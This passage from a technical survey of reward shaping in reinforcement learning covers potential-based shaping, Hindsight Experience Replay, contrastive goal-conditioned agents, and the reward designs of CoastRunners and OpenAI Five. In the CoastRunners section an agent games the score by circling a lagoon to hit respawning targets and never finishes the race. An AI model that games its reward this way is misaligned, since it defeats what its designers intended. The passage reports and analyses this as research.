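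An untrained agent cannot know that it would collect the 0.5 anyway. Under Wiewiora's equivalence, the potential acts as the agent's starting values, so at the halfway point the agent in effect starts out expecting a return of −0.5, although no return in the actual task is below zero. Dying gives it exactly zero, so dying looks better than carrying on. The equivalence is only approximate for PPO, but the rise in early deaths fits it.

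The lava warning cannot correct this. Lowering the potential next to the lava penalizes the agent more for entering those cells, but it also raises the reward for then stepping into the lava, from 0.5 to about 0.62 in this example. The warning also lowers the potential of the opening, which has lava beside it. In the experiment, the warning barely changed the score or the number of deaths.

The shortest-path potential has the same flaw, and in the bottom-row example the agent would earn 1.17 for stepping into the lava. Yet early deaths rose less under it than under the straight-line potential, probably because it draws agents towards the opening instead of up against the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the death counts as exploratory, since their registered tests concerned the speed of learning. Still, the guarantee about the best policy does not ensure safety during training, which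 matters to a designer who trains a real robot this way.

### Shifting the whole potential

Adding the same constant c to the potential of every non-final state does not change how the designer ranks those states, but it does change the shaping rewards. Each step between non-final states earns (1 − γ)c less, and a step into a final state earns c less because the potential there stays at zero.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such a shift helps. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with the same value Q₀ for every action. The first time it tries an action, its estimate for that action rises if r + F + γQ₀ is greater than Q₀, or in other words if

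r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

For the potential to guide the agent, steps to a better state should pass this test and steps to a worse state should fail it. If the task reward is −1 for every step and Q₀ is 0, good and bad steps may both fail. The agent then avoids the action it has just tried, even if that action was right.

The solution is to shift the potential so that each ordinary step earns an extra (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. In this case the extra is 1, which cancels the −1. With γ = 0.95, this means lowering every potential by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and the agent then earns an extra 20 for ending the episode anywhere. In Müller and Kudenko's grid task, the agent with the correct shift learned very quickly in some runs. In others it never learned within the training budget, because it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. When the task rewarded only the goal, the required shift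 was small. Agents with that shift learned quickly, and agents with any other shift tested did not learn at all.

The rule is less exact for neural networks, whose starting values vary and change with every update. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 per step, the shift that cancelled the −1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives +1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, shifts that lowered the reward per step helped, and shifts that raised it prevented learning. This agrees with the formula, although the short conference version of Müller and Kudenko's paper gives the opposite sign for Cart Pole.

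Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift to explain another failure. In SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. In almost every episode of those runs, the agent looped until time ran out. The other seven runs ended with success rates between 94% and 100%. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still, 0.01 × b/B per step. It makes no difference to the discounted total, but without discounting it adds up over 324 steps. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected a total reward of 2.5 to 2.8, compared with about 2.1 for an episode that reached the goal.

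They therefore raised every potential by 1, so that standing still carried a small penalty. Two of the ten new runs still never learned the task, while all ten unguided runs did. The reward for standing still does not fully explain the failures, and the cause remains unknown. Shaping may make what the critic has to learn harder, though this has not been tested. The critic has to learn the value of each state minus its potential, which depends on a distance that the agent often cannot see. A smaller view should make this worse, but every run with the shortest-path potential in LavaCrossing learned the task with either view, and the registered test showed no sign that the size of the view changed the benefit of shaping.

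They did not try the shift in LavaCrossing, where it might have been more useful. With the shortest-path potential raised by 1, a step into lava from the halfway point would earn −0.5 instead of +0.5. The step into the goal would also lose about 0.92, nearly all of the task reward for getting there.

### The ideal potential is the solution

Ng and colleagues suggested V*, the value function of the best policy, as an especially good potential. In the corridor of eleven cells, with γ = 0.9, cells 7, 8 and 9 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If these values are used as the potential, a step right from cell 8 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step left earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17. The best action earns zero everywhere in the corridor, including at the goal, where the task reward of 1 cancels the loss of potential. Any other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

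V* would also have kept the agent away from the lava. V* is positive in every cell from which the agent can reach the goal, so a step into lava would always earn a negative reward. The shortest-path potential ranks the ordinary cells much as V* does, but it makes them all negative and so ranks them below the lava.

But a designer who knows V* has already solved most of the problem. Laud (2004) points out in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who knows V* can compute the best policy directly once they also know where each action leads.

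The shortest-path potential comes close to this. The training program needs the full map to calculate it and has to solve each new maze. A program that used those numbers to choose its moves would take the shortest path to the goal. The agent never saw the map, so it still had to learn how to find an opening from the few cells in view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the agent on new maps without shaping, where it had to rely on the rule that the designers' solutions to the training mazes had helped it learn.

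The straight-line potential requires only the positions of the agent and the goal, but it was less useful. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from delivering the map knowledge through the reward. The researchers could have tested this by giving the critic the shortest-path distance directly, with no shaping reward, but they did not.

Even V* can fail as a potential if the agent's starting values are wrong. When Müller and Kudenko used it in a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose values all started at 1 or at −1 had still not learned the route after 100,000 steps, while agents that started at zero learned it quickly. If the starting values are too high, the agent has to try every action before it can settle on the good one. If they are too low, a poor action tried early can have a higher estimated value than the actions the agent has not tried.

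Some researchers try to avoid relying on the designer's knowledge by using the agent's own value estimates as the potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), which takes this approach, describes designing good potentials without heuristics as a persistent challenge. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the method helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

### How much a good guide saves

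Several researchers have tried to calculate how much experience a guide can save. Laud, in a doctoral thesis under Gerald DeJong, introduced the reward horizon, the smallest number of steps H such that, in every state that some near-optimal policy can reach, an action that looks nearly best over the next H steps is nearly best overall. In the unguided corridor, an agent in cell 0 has to look ten steps ahead before any reward distinguishes right from left. Laud proved that using V* as the potential makes the reward horizon one in any task.

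Laud also proved that a simple algorithm can learn from less experience when the horizon is short. The algorithm takes one state at a time, samples every possible plan of H steps from it, and fixes the best first action. With high probability it finds a near-optimal policy, and the number of episodes it needs depends on how many states such a policy is likely to visit rather than on the total number of states. In the worst case, the experience needed grows exponentially with H, so shortening the horizon can greatly reduce it. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a limited number of possible next states after each action, and a way to restart the task. The algorithm must also know H, or try 1, 2, 3 and so on with some outside test of whether the result is good enough. PPO works differently, so the result explains why shaping can help but doesn't predict how many steps PPO will need.

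A designer who does not know all of V* can still shorten the horizon. Laud showed that knowing the values of some waypoints is enough, provided the best policy nearly always reaches one of them within H steps. All other states can share one low potential. In LavaCrossing, the opening would be an obvious waypoint.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, studied how much an approximate guide helps. They assume that the designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of every state's value, and that for some factor β, βṼ is at least the true value V* in every state. βṼ is therefore an upper bound on each state's value. Their algorithm uses Ṽ to scale the exploration bonuses and caps value estimates at βṼ, rather than adding a potential-based shaping reward.

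The agent soon stops taking any action that looks worse than the best alternative even when the states it leads to are as good as their ceilings allow. It then stops visiting states it could reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues bound the agent's regret, the total return it loses during training compared with the best policy. The main term in an ordinary bound grows with the square root of the number of states. In their bound, only the states that the guide cannot rule out count towards this term.

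The researchers illustrated this with a double corridor, in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end. A decent guide rules out most of the half without the goal, and it helped a lot. A single corridor has no wrong half to rule out, so the guide helped much less. Guides with a very large β, which set loose ceilings, also helped less. The proof assumes a finite set of states, episodes of fixed length, rewards between 0 and 1, and an algorithm that knows the reward function. In the simulations, the researchers made Ṽ by distorting the true V*, so they had to solve each maze before making a guide to it.

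These results concern algorithms built for proofs. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a measure that would predict how common algorithms such as PPO behave. They began with a very simple learner. At each point in the episode, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m rounds of random play to the end, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions to choose from and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. They rewrite this as T² × Aᴴ, where

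H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the learner at least an even chance of finding the best policy. If only one sequence of T actions earns any reward, H is about T, and the training required grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If every correct action earns 1, H is only about 1 + log_A T, ignoring constants and smaller terms, because random play is enough to show which action is better. H stays the same if all these rewards arrive together at the end. So a delayed reward need not be hard to learn from if random play gives some sign of which early actions were good.

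Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon, H, for 155 tasks from video games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, the action that was best if the agent played randomly afterwards was also best overall. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. H also predicted the number of steps PPO needed more accurately than earlier measures did.

It was less successful at predicting the effect of shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. These correlations are modest, though the researchers describe the predictions as accurate. For DQN, an older measure reached a correlation of 0.70.

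Part of the reason may be that the simple learner compares returns from whole episodes. A potential whose terms cancel completely by the end of the episode adds the same constant to all those returns, so it cannot change H. PPO and DQN learn from individual steps and may benefit from the same potential. The measure also covers only tasks without randomness and with a fixed list of actions, and it doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. Calculating it requires a complete table of the task.

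### A humanoid that learns to run

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested potential-based shaping on a much larger problem. The researchers trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run, with PPO controlling ten leg joints. The basic reward favoured matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised high torque, jerky movement and falling. They then added three pieces of advice about posture: keep the torso upright, the body about 0.60 metres above the ground, and the legs straight and symmetrical.

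They gave this advice in two forms. In the direct form, the agent received a reward at every step for being in a good posture. In the potential-based form, the same posture scores served as potentials, so the agent gained reward when its posture improved and lost reward when it got worse. They trained ten agents with each form and ten with the basic reward alone.

The potential-based agents learned only slightly faster than the others. This is compatible with the theory, because the basic reward already measured at every step how well the agent was matching the commanded speed. Potential-based advice speeds up learning less when the agent does not have to look far ahead, much as in SimpleCrossing. The gain in consistency was more noticeable, with a variance in final reward between runs of 0.95 with the potential-based advice, 1.91 with the direct advice and 2.03 with none.

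The potential-based advice was also easier to tune. When the researchers varied the weight of each piece of advice from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based agents changed little. Agents with heavily weighted direct advice followed it at the expense of running well. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Even at normal weights, direct advice held the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the value the designers had chosen by hand. Potential-based agents ran at 0.639 metres, so the advice had constrained their height less.

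However, Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula because including it made training unstable, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. The agent therefore also received a small direct reward for good posture, equal to a hundredth of the potential at each step. Even at ten times the normal weight, this extra reward is small, which probably helps explain why the weights mattered so little.

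Their result also shows that guiding an agent can be hard to separate from specifying how it should behave. Agents with only the basic reward ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. The inward stance probably kept them from falling when they were untrained, and they never unlearned it. Both forms of advice corrected the problem. An exact potential cannot make straight legs part of the goal, but it can steer an agent away from a poor habit early in training.

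Jeon and colleagues recommended the potential-based form for robots, but most recent humanoid research does not use it. Gupta and colleagues had observed in 2022 that designers rarely use strict potential-based shaping. A common approach in 2025 and 2026 is to reward the robot directly for copying a reference motion, often a recording of a person. *OmniTrack* (2026) describes the usual formula as a tracking reward plus a penalty for excessive actions and violations of joint limits. *UniAct* (2025) uses a similar combination. *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026) adds a reward for heading towards a target, and its robot climbs onto a 75-centimetre box. The approach now has its own large benchmark, *HumanTracker* (2026).

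Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Autonomy*, show how much knowledge such a reward can contain. They took a single stride from a recording of a person running and used an optimisation program to fit it to the physics of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. From that stride they produced a library of gaits at speeds from 1.2 to 3.6 metres per second. The agent earns a large reward for staying close to the reference gait and a smaller one for matching the commanded speed. It is also penalised when its error does not shrink fast enough. Like a potential-based reward, this penalty depends on how the error changes, but the agent never gets it back, so the penalties do not cancel out. The real robot reached 3.3 metres per second.

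Other designers describe the gait by hand. In *FORGE* (2026), the rewards cover when each foot should touch the ground, how flat it should be when the robot stands still, and how the hands should move at each speed. In robot-arm research, *Beyond Pixels* (2026) still uses potential-based rewards but adds progress through milestones, because the plain version can make training unstable.

By providing a reference motion, the designer specifies most of how the robot should move, but the agent still has to discover which joint commands produce that motion without a fall. Because the tracking reward is direct, a robot that found a better way to run would lose reward for departing from the recording.

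## A robot arm rewarded only for success

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI (2017) rewarded a robot arm only for success and gave it no reference motion or other guidance along the way. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, they objected to the work that reward shaping requires. They cited an earlier robot that learned to stack one brick on another, whose designers had to balance five complicated terms in the reward function. They argued that shaping takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and that nobody can do it without knowing what good behaviour might look like.

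Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) lets an agent learn more from its failures. A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a net further to the right. An ordinary agent that receives the same reward for every miss learns little or nothing from missing.

### Learning from the goal it did reach

HER needs an agent that can pursue many goals. The agent's networks take the goal as an input alongside the state, so a single policy can cover every target position on a table. After each attempt, the algorithm does the following:

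1. It stores every step with the goal the agent was pursuing and the reward for that goal.
2. It picks a new goal that the agent did reach, such as the place where the box ended up.
3. It stores every step again with the new goal and a recomputed reward.
4. It trains the networks on a random mixture of both versions.

Suppose the arm has to push a box from (5, 0) to (5, 12) on a table, with coordinates in centimetres. The reward after each step is 0 if the box is within 7 cm of the goal and −1 otherwise. The arm misses the box on its first step, then clips it and sends it the wrong way, to (13, −6). That position becomes the new goal.

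| Step | Box after the step | Distance to (5, 12) | Reward | Distance to (13, −6) | Recomputed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | 12.0 | −1 | 10.0 | −1 |
| 2 | (8, −2) | 14.3 | −1 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 | (12, −5) | 18.4 | −1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (13, −6) | 19.7 | −1 | 0.0 | 0 |

Every step earns −1 under the original goal, so the rewards don't distinguish the contact in step 2 from the miss in step 1. Step 2 brings the box within the tolerance of the new goal, so the agent learns that this kind of contact sends a box in this direction. The policy receives the target's position relative to the box, which helps it apply what it learned to other boxes and targets.

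The agent chose these actions while pursuing (5, 12), not (13, −6). HER therefore requires an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Swapping the goal is valid because the goal affects the arm's actions but not how the box responds to them.

Relabelling can still mislead the agent. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) imagine an action that puts the agent in a random state and ends the episode. If that state becomes the new goal, the action looks perfect, although it would rarely lead there again. They had not seen this cause trouble in practice. A more common limit is that the arm has to touch the box before relabelling helps. If the box never moves, the new goal is the box's starting point, and every step counts as a success.

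A toy task shows how much relabelling can help. The agent has to turn a random string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. DQN alone solved this for strings of up to 13 bits. DQN with HER solved it for strings of up to 50 bits, and there are about a quadrillion possible 50-bit strings.

### Three tasks and a real arm

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm moves a box across a table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target out of the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifts a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of the target, or the puck within 20 cm. The agent learned with DDPG, an algorithm related to Q-learning that handles continuous movements.

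Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states, a form of intrinsic reward, produced only some progress on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly, though Andrychowicz and colleagues report learning curves rather than exact success rates. The arm mastered sliding only when the new goals came from later in the same attempt, with about four or eight relabelled copies of each step.

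Relabelling also helped when every attempt had the same target, but the arm learned faster when the targets varied. A designer who cares about only one target should therefore still train on several.

The researchers then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch arm, with no training on the real robot. It succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had learned from exact box positions, but on the real robot a separate network estimated the position from camera images. After the team retrained the policy in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five trials. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the policy could work outside the simulator.

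### Why the distance rewards failed

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with rewards based on distance:

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ.

Here g is the target, and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the step. The agent is penalized for the remaining distance when λ = 0, and rewarded for reducing the distance when λ = 1. The best version was the negative squared distance, with λ = 0 and p = 2, but no version solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and rewarding the agent for moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

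They offered two explanations. The first is that the reward depends on distance at every step, while success depends only on whether the object is close enough at the end. The second is that a distance reward penalises clumsy early pushes, and some of their agents learned not to touch the box at all.

A small calculation makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target, and an untrained arm is equally likely to knock it 10 cm closer or 10 cm further away. If the penalty is the squared distance in metres, leaving the box alone gives a penalty of 0.04 per step. Pushing it gives either 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05, so the arm does better by keeping away until it can aim. Under the binary reward, a bad push doesn't lower the reward, because the arm was already receiving −1.

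But the distance reward in this experiment replaced the task reward instead of being added to it, so the experiment did not test potential-based shaping. With λ = 1, the formula is a potential difference without the factor γ. Over a long attempt, the total rewards of different policies then differ almost entirely because of a small leftover reward for being in states with high potential. With the experiment's γ of 0.98, that leftover is a fiftieth of the potential per step.

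Later results make the failure look less general. Plappert and colleagues, several of whom had worked on HER, trained agents on revised versions of the tasks with a tolerance of 5 cm. With HER, these agents learned from distance rewards, although they learned better from binary ones. Without HER, DDPG usually learned more easily from distance rewards. The team suggested that values are simpler to estimate when the network only has to separate success from failure. They also thought that a distance reward biases the agent towards the direct route, even though a robot hand might do better to grasp an object properly before turning it.

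*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) reports that HER often failed with dense rewards, but relabelling with goals drawn directly from the goal space worked reasonably well. The complete failure in 2017 probably resulted partly from the combination of reward and algorithm.

### What the designers still supplied

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced relabelling as a solution that "does not require any domain knowledge". That description fits the relabelling step in the bit-flipping task, but the robot experiments relied on a good deal of domain knowledge.

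The designers defined a goal as the three coordinates of an object, so success did not depend on how the object was turned or where the gripper finished. They also chose the tolerances of 7 and 20 cm. They kept the gripper at a fixed angle because none of the tasks required it to rotate. The simulator supplied the object's exact position, so the program could work out which goal the arm had reached and recompute the reward.

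They also chose where attempts began. For pick-and-place, they recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training attempts from it. Without this, they could not train a successful policy. They later found that the arm could learn without the recorded state if some targets were on the table and others in the air. But the designers also chose this mixture, and it gave the arm some easier problems to begin with.

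With HER, the designers no longer had to assume anything about the route the object should take. They still had to measure the distance between the object and the target, because the binary reward depends on whether that distance is within the tolerance. A distance reward is higher whenever the object is closer to the target, which would be misleading if a wall stood in the way, as the straight-line potential was in LavaCrossing. A badly chosen tolerance makes the arm imprecise or slow to learn, but does not send it the wrong way.

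So HER does seem to need less knowledge about how to do the task, while the goal space and the tolerance mostly define the task itself. The exception is the recorded grasp, which encodes the hint that lifting a box begins with holding it. The designers put this hint in the starting state, but a shaping reward for grasping would have contained it too.

### Agents that learn without a success test

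More recent agents do without the tolerance during training as well. In contrastive reinforcement learning, one network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another does the same for a possible future state, ψ(g). The inner product of the two lists is a score. Training raises the score for states that the agent went on to reach in the same attempt and lowers it for states from other attempts. The ideal score, up to a term that does not depend on the action, is

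log p(g | s, a) − log p(g),

which measures how much more likely the agent is to reach g after this action than in general. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal it has been given. Like HER, the method treats later states as goals, but the designer needs a tolerance only to measure success afterwards.

In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave a simulated arm one example of the desired final state, such as a peg in a hole, and had it pursue that goal in every attempt. Random actions never reached any of the three arm goals in 600,000 attempts at each. On average, the contrastive agent first succeeded after 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block to another bin and 15,895 at inserting the peg. It did better than a version that practised on easier goals chosen by people. In the bin task, the arm learned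 to flick the block over the wall in one training run and to pick it up gently in another.

The contrastive agent also beat an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, on the dense reward that came with the arm tasks. The SAC agent's reward kept rising during training, but the agent rarely reached the goal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two agents also used different learning algorithms.

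Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, investigated why this works. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent acts as if each state carried a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g), its similarity to the goal in the agent's own representation. At first, nearly every state is similar to the goal in this representation. Training lowers the similarity of places the agent has visited without finding the goal, so it goes elsewhere. Once it succeeds, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal. The researchers connect this to reward shaping. In effect, the agent has a dense reward built from its own experience, as in Konidaris and Barto's work.

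With deeper networks, the same approach handles harder tasks. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) compares networks of 4 and 64 layers by how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. The deeper network raised this number from 308 to 762 in an arm-pushing task and from 13 to 649 for a simulated humanoid. The deep agents outperformed SAC with HER on most of the ten tasks. In one maze, the 4-layer network's values resembled straight-line distance, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the path around it. The deeper agent had learned for itself roughly the same information that the shortest-path potential supplied in LavaCrossing.

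Park, Son and colleagues (2026) added planning in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*. Their agent uses its learned representation to place waypoints between the current state and the goal, then heads for the furthest one it seems able to reach. It chooses how many waypoints to use as it goes. The agent learned to build towers of up to eight simulated cubes, and to stack five with a gripper, a task on which SAC with HER and the other baselines never succeeded. It needed a great deal of simulated experience and was given the cubes' positions instead of camera images.

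Contact with objects remains difficult, and one remedy reintroduces some of the designer's knowledge. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* that contrastive agents get too few examples of the brief moments when a robot touches an object. Their method draws more training examples from moments when the robot and object are about a certain distance apart. In a simulated pick-and-place task, success rose from 27% with ordinary contrastive learning to 57%, while SAC with HER reached 0.4%. On a real air-hockey table, their robot hit 12 of 20 targets, compared with 5 for the ordinary contrastive agent and none for SAC with HER. The designer has to supply the contact distance and specify which parts of the state belong to the robot and which to the object.

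Even without such help, someone has to define the goal. In a standard test called Ant, a four-legged robot walks to a point on a flat plane. According to *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), the default hand-written reward combines speed towards the goal, a bonus for a healthy pose and a penalty on control. A contrastive agent uses none of these, but the designer still chooses the two coordinates of the torso as the goal. This leaves posture open, so a designer who wanted a robot to walk would have to specify that too. In Wang and colleagues' work, a humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network threw itself at its target, and one controlled by a 256-layer network vaulted over a wall.

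Other tasks are hard to express as a state to reach. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) points out that HER and contrastive learning assume each state corresponds to one goal. Many different states could satisfy a goal such as "wash up the dishes", and one state could satisfy several goals. The paper's agent learns about 512 goals from every step in Craftax, a game with randomly generated worlds. The goals range from standing next to a tree to making a diamond pickaxe, and the designers had to define the condition for success for each one.

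## Two games rewarded by in-game events: a boat race and Dota 2

Video games come with scores and rules for winning, which seem to give researchers a ready-made definition of success. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to steer a racing boat with the game's score as the reward, and the agent ignored the race. In 2018 and 2019, they trained OpenAI Five to control a whole team in the battle game Dota 2. They wrote their own reward for it, based on events such as earning gold and destroying towers, and it beat the world champions. Both agents earned reward for things that happened well before the result.

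### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the boat-racing game CoastRunners in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the game's aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players. The human players may have been trying to win the race rather than collect points, so the 20% difference is not a reliable measure of skill.

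The game's developers built this guide, and it probably works well enough for human players, who already know that the goal of a race is to finish. The researchers used the game's score, which did not include that knowledge. They had added CoastRunners to an internal benchmark of racing games because they "assumed" the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

The agent in the boat race received points for hitting targets but no reward for finishing, so the points had no finishing reward to distort. DeepMind (2020) is therefore not quite right to attribute the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. If the researchers had only converted the points into a potential-based reward, every policy would have had the same return, including one that never left the starting line. They had to reward finishing before a shaping reward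 could guide the agent towards it.

It also mattered that the targets reappeared. If each had given points only once, the agent would soon have collected all the points in the lagoon and had to move along the course to earn more.

### A price list for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them in a constant stream. Heroes become stronger by using the gold and experience they earn from killing creeps and enemy heroes. The game ends when one team destroys the ancient, the main building in the other team's base.

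A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game, so a reward for the result alone would have been very sparse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the reward used instead, and the table shows some of its entries. A team reward goes to all five heroes.

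| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | Hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | Hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
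| Each second outside an assigned lane | −0.15 | Hero |

A hero who kills an enemy also gains a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded too. The designers thought the combined reward was too high, so they gave the kill itself a penalty of −0.6. A kill still earns a positive total.

A hero with a fraction x of its full health earns the fraction (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2 of the 2 points for health. The agent loses about 0.56 points when a hero drops from full health to half, and about 1.44 when it drops from half to nothing. For buildings, the agent earns two-thirds of the reward gradually as it does damage and the rest when the building is destroyed.

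Berner and colleagues wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on team members' familiarity with the game. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero earns reward for gaining gold but loses no reward when it spends the gold or drops it on dying. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle was similarly rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away.

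### Game time, opponents and team spirit

The designers made three adjustments to these numbers. Heroes become much stronger during a game, so the later stages produce far more gold, kills and destroyed buildings. To stop the agent from concentrating on those stages, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes played. A barracks is worth 6 at the start, 2.16 after 20 minutes and about 0.6 after 45. Since the 5 for winning does not shrink, it also counts for more and more relative to everything else. At the start, a hero that keeps its own rewards earns as much from 833 gold as from the entry for winning. After 40 minutes it would need about 6,400 gold.

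OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. If a team destroys a tower worth 2.25, each of its heroes gains 2.25 and each opponent loses 2.25, so defending a tower matters as much as attacking one. If all ten heroes collect 100 gold each, every hero gains 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a net reward of zero. According to OpenAI's announcement of the system (2018), the subtraction was meant to keep the agents from finding situations in which both teams profit. Without it, two copies of the same agent might have learned to leave each other alone and gather gold.

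The third adjustment, which the team called team spirit, sets how far heroes share their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ by itself and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ runs from 0 (each hero keeps its own reward) to 1 (all five share equally). Suppose one hero earns 3 in a fight, a second dies to make this possible and loses 1, a third earns 0.5 for helping, and the other two are elsewhere and earn nothing. The average is 0.5.

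| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the fight | 3 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Dies | −1 | −0.55 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Helps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The hero that dies gains more reward than it loses once τ is above two-thirds, so a high τ makes sacrifices for the team worthwhile. It also makes learning harder at first. At τ = 1, the two absent heroes receive 0.5 each whatever they were doing, so they have difficulty learning which of their actions were useful. Berner and colleagues therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In their tests, agents that shared no reward learned fastest at the very beginning, but a τ of about 0.5 soon worked better.

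### What the guide saved, and how well the agent played

OpenAI twice tried rewarding only the result of the game. The first attempt, which it reported in 2018, used an earlier agent that played a one-against-one version. Without the shaping reward, this agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a system for rating players. The team equated that rating with semi-professional play. The best agent with the shaping reward reached 90.

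In the five-player game, an agent trained in a small experiment with a result-only reward reached a TrueSkill of 155, which surprised the researchers. A program that follows hand-written rules scores about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scored 254. A lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. The ratings for the two versions of the game are not comparable. The result-only agent played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights later in the game, and it needed far more experience than an agent with the shaping reward. The researchers also gave it a time horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the reward was not the only difference between the runs.

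So the guide saved a great deal of training, but the agent could learn a fair amount of Dota without it. Some individual skills also seem learnable without a specific reward. For the one-against-one game, the team had written a special reward for "creep blocking", which means standing in front of one's own creeps to slow them down. A team member later left a two-against-two agent training over a holiday, and it learned creep blocking without that reward.

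The designers also built their knowledge of the game into parts of the system other than the reward. Hand-written rules controlled which items the heroes bought, the order in which they improved their abilities, and how they used the courier that delivers items. The agent received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of an image of the screen.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won one of three games against Team Secret, a professional team, and then lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. From October 2018 to April 2019, it won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams, ending with a 2–0 victory over OG, the world champions. These games used 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out a few items. In a public trial that April, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

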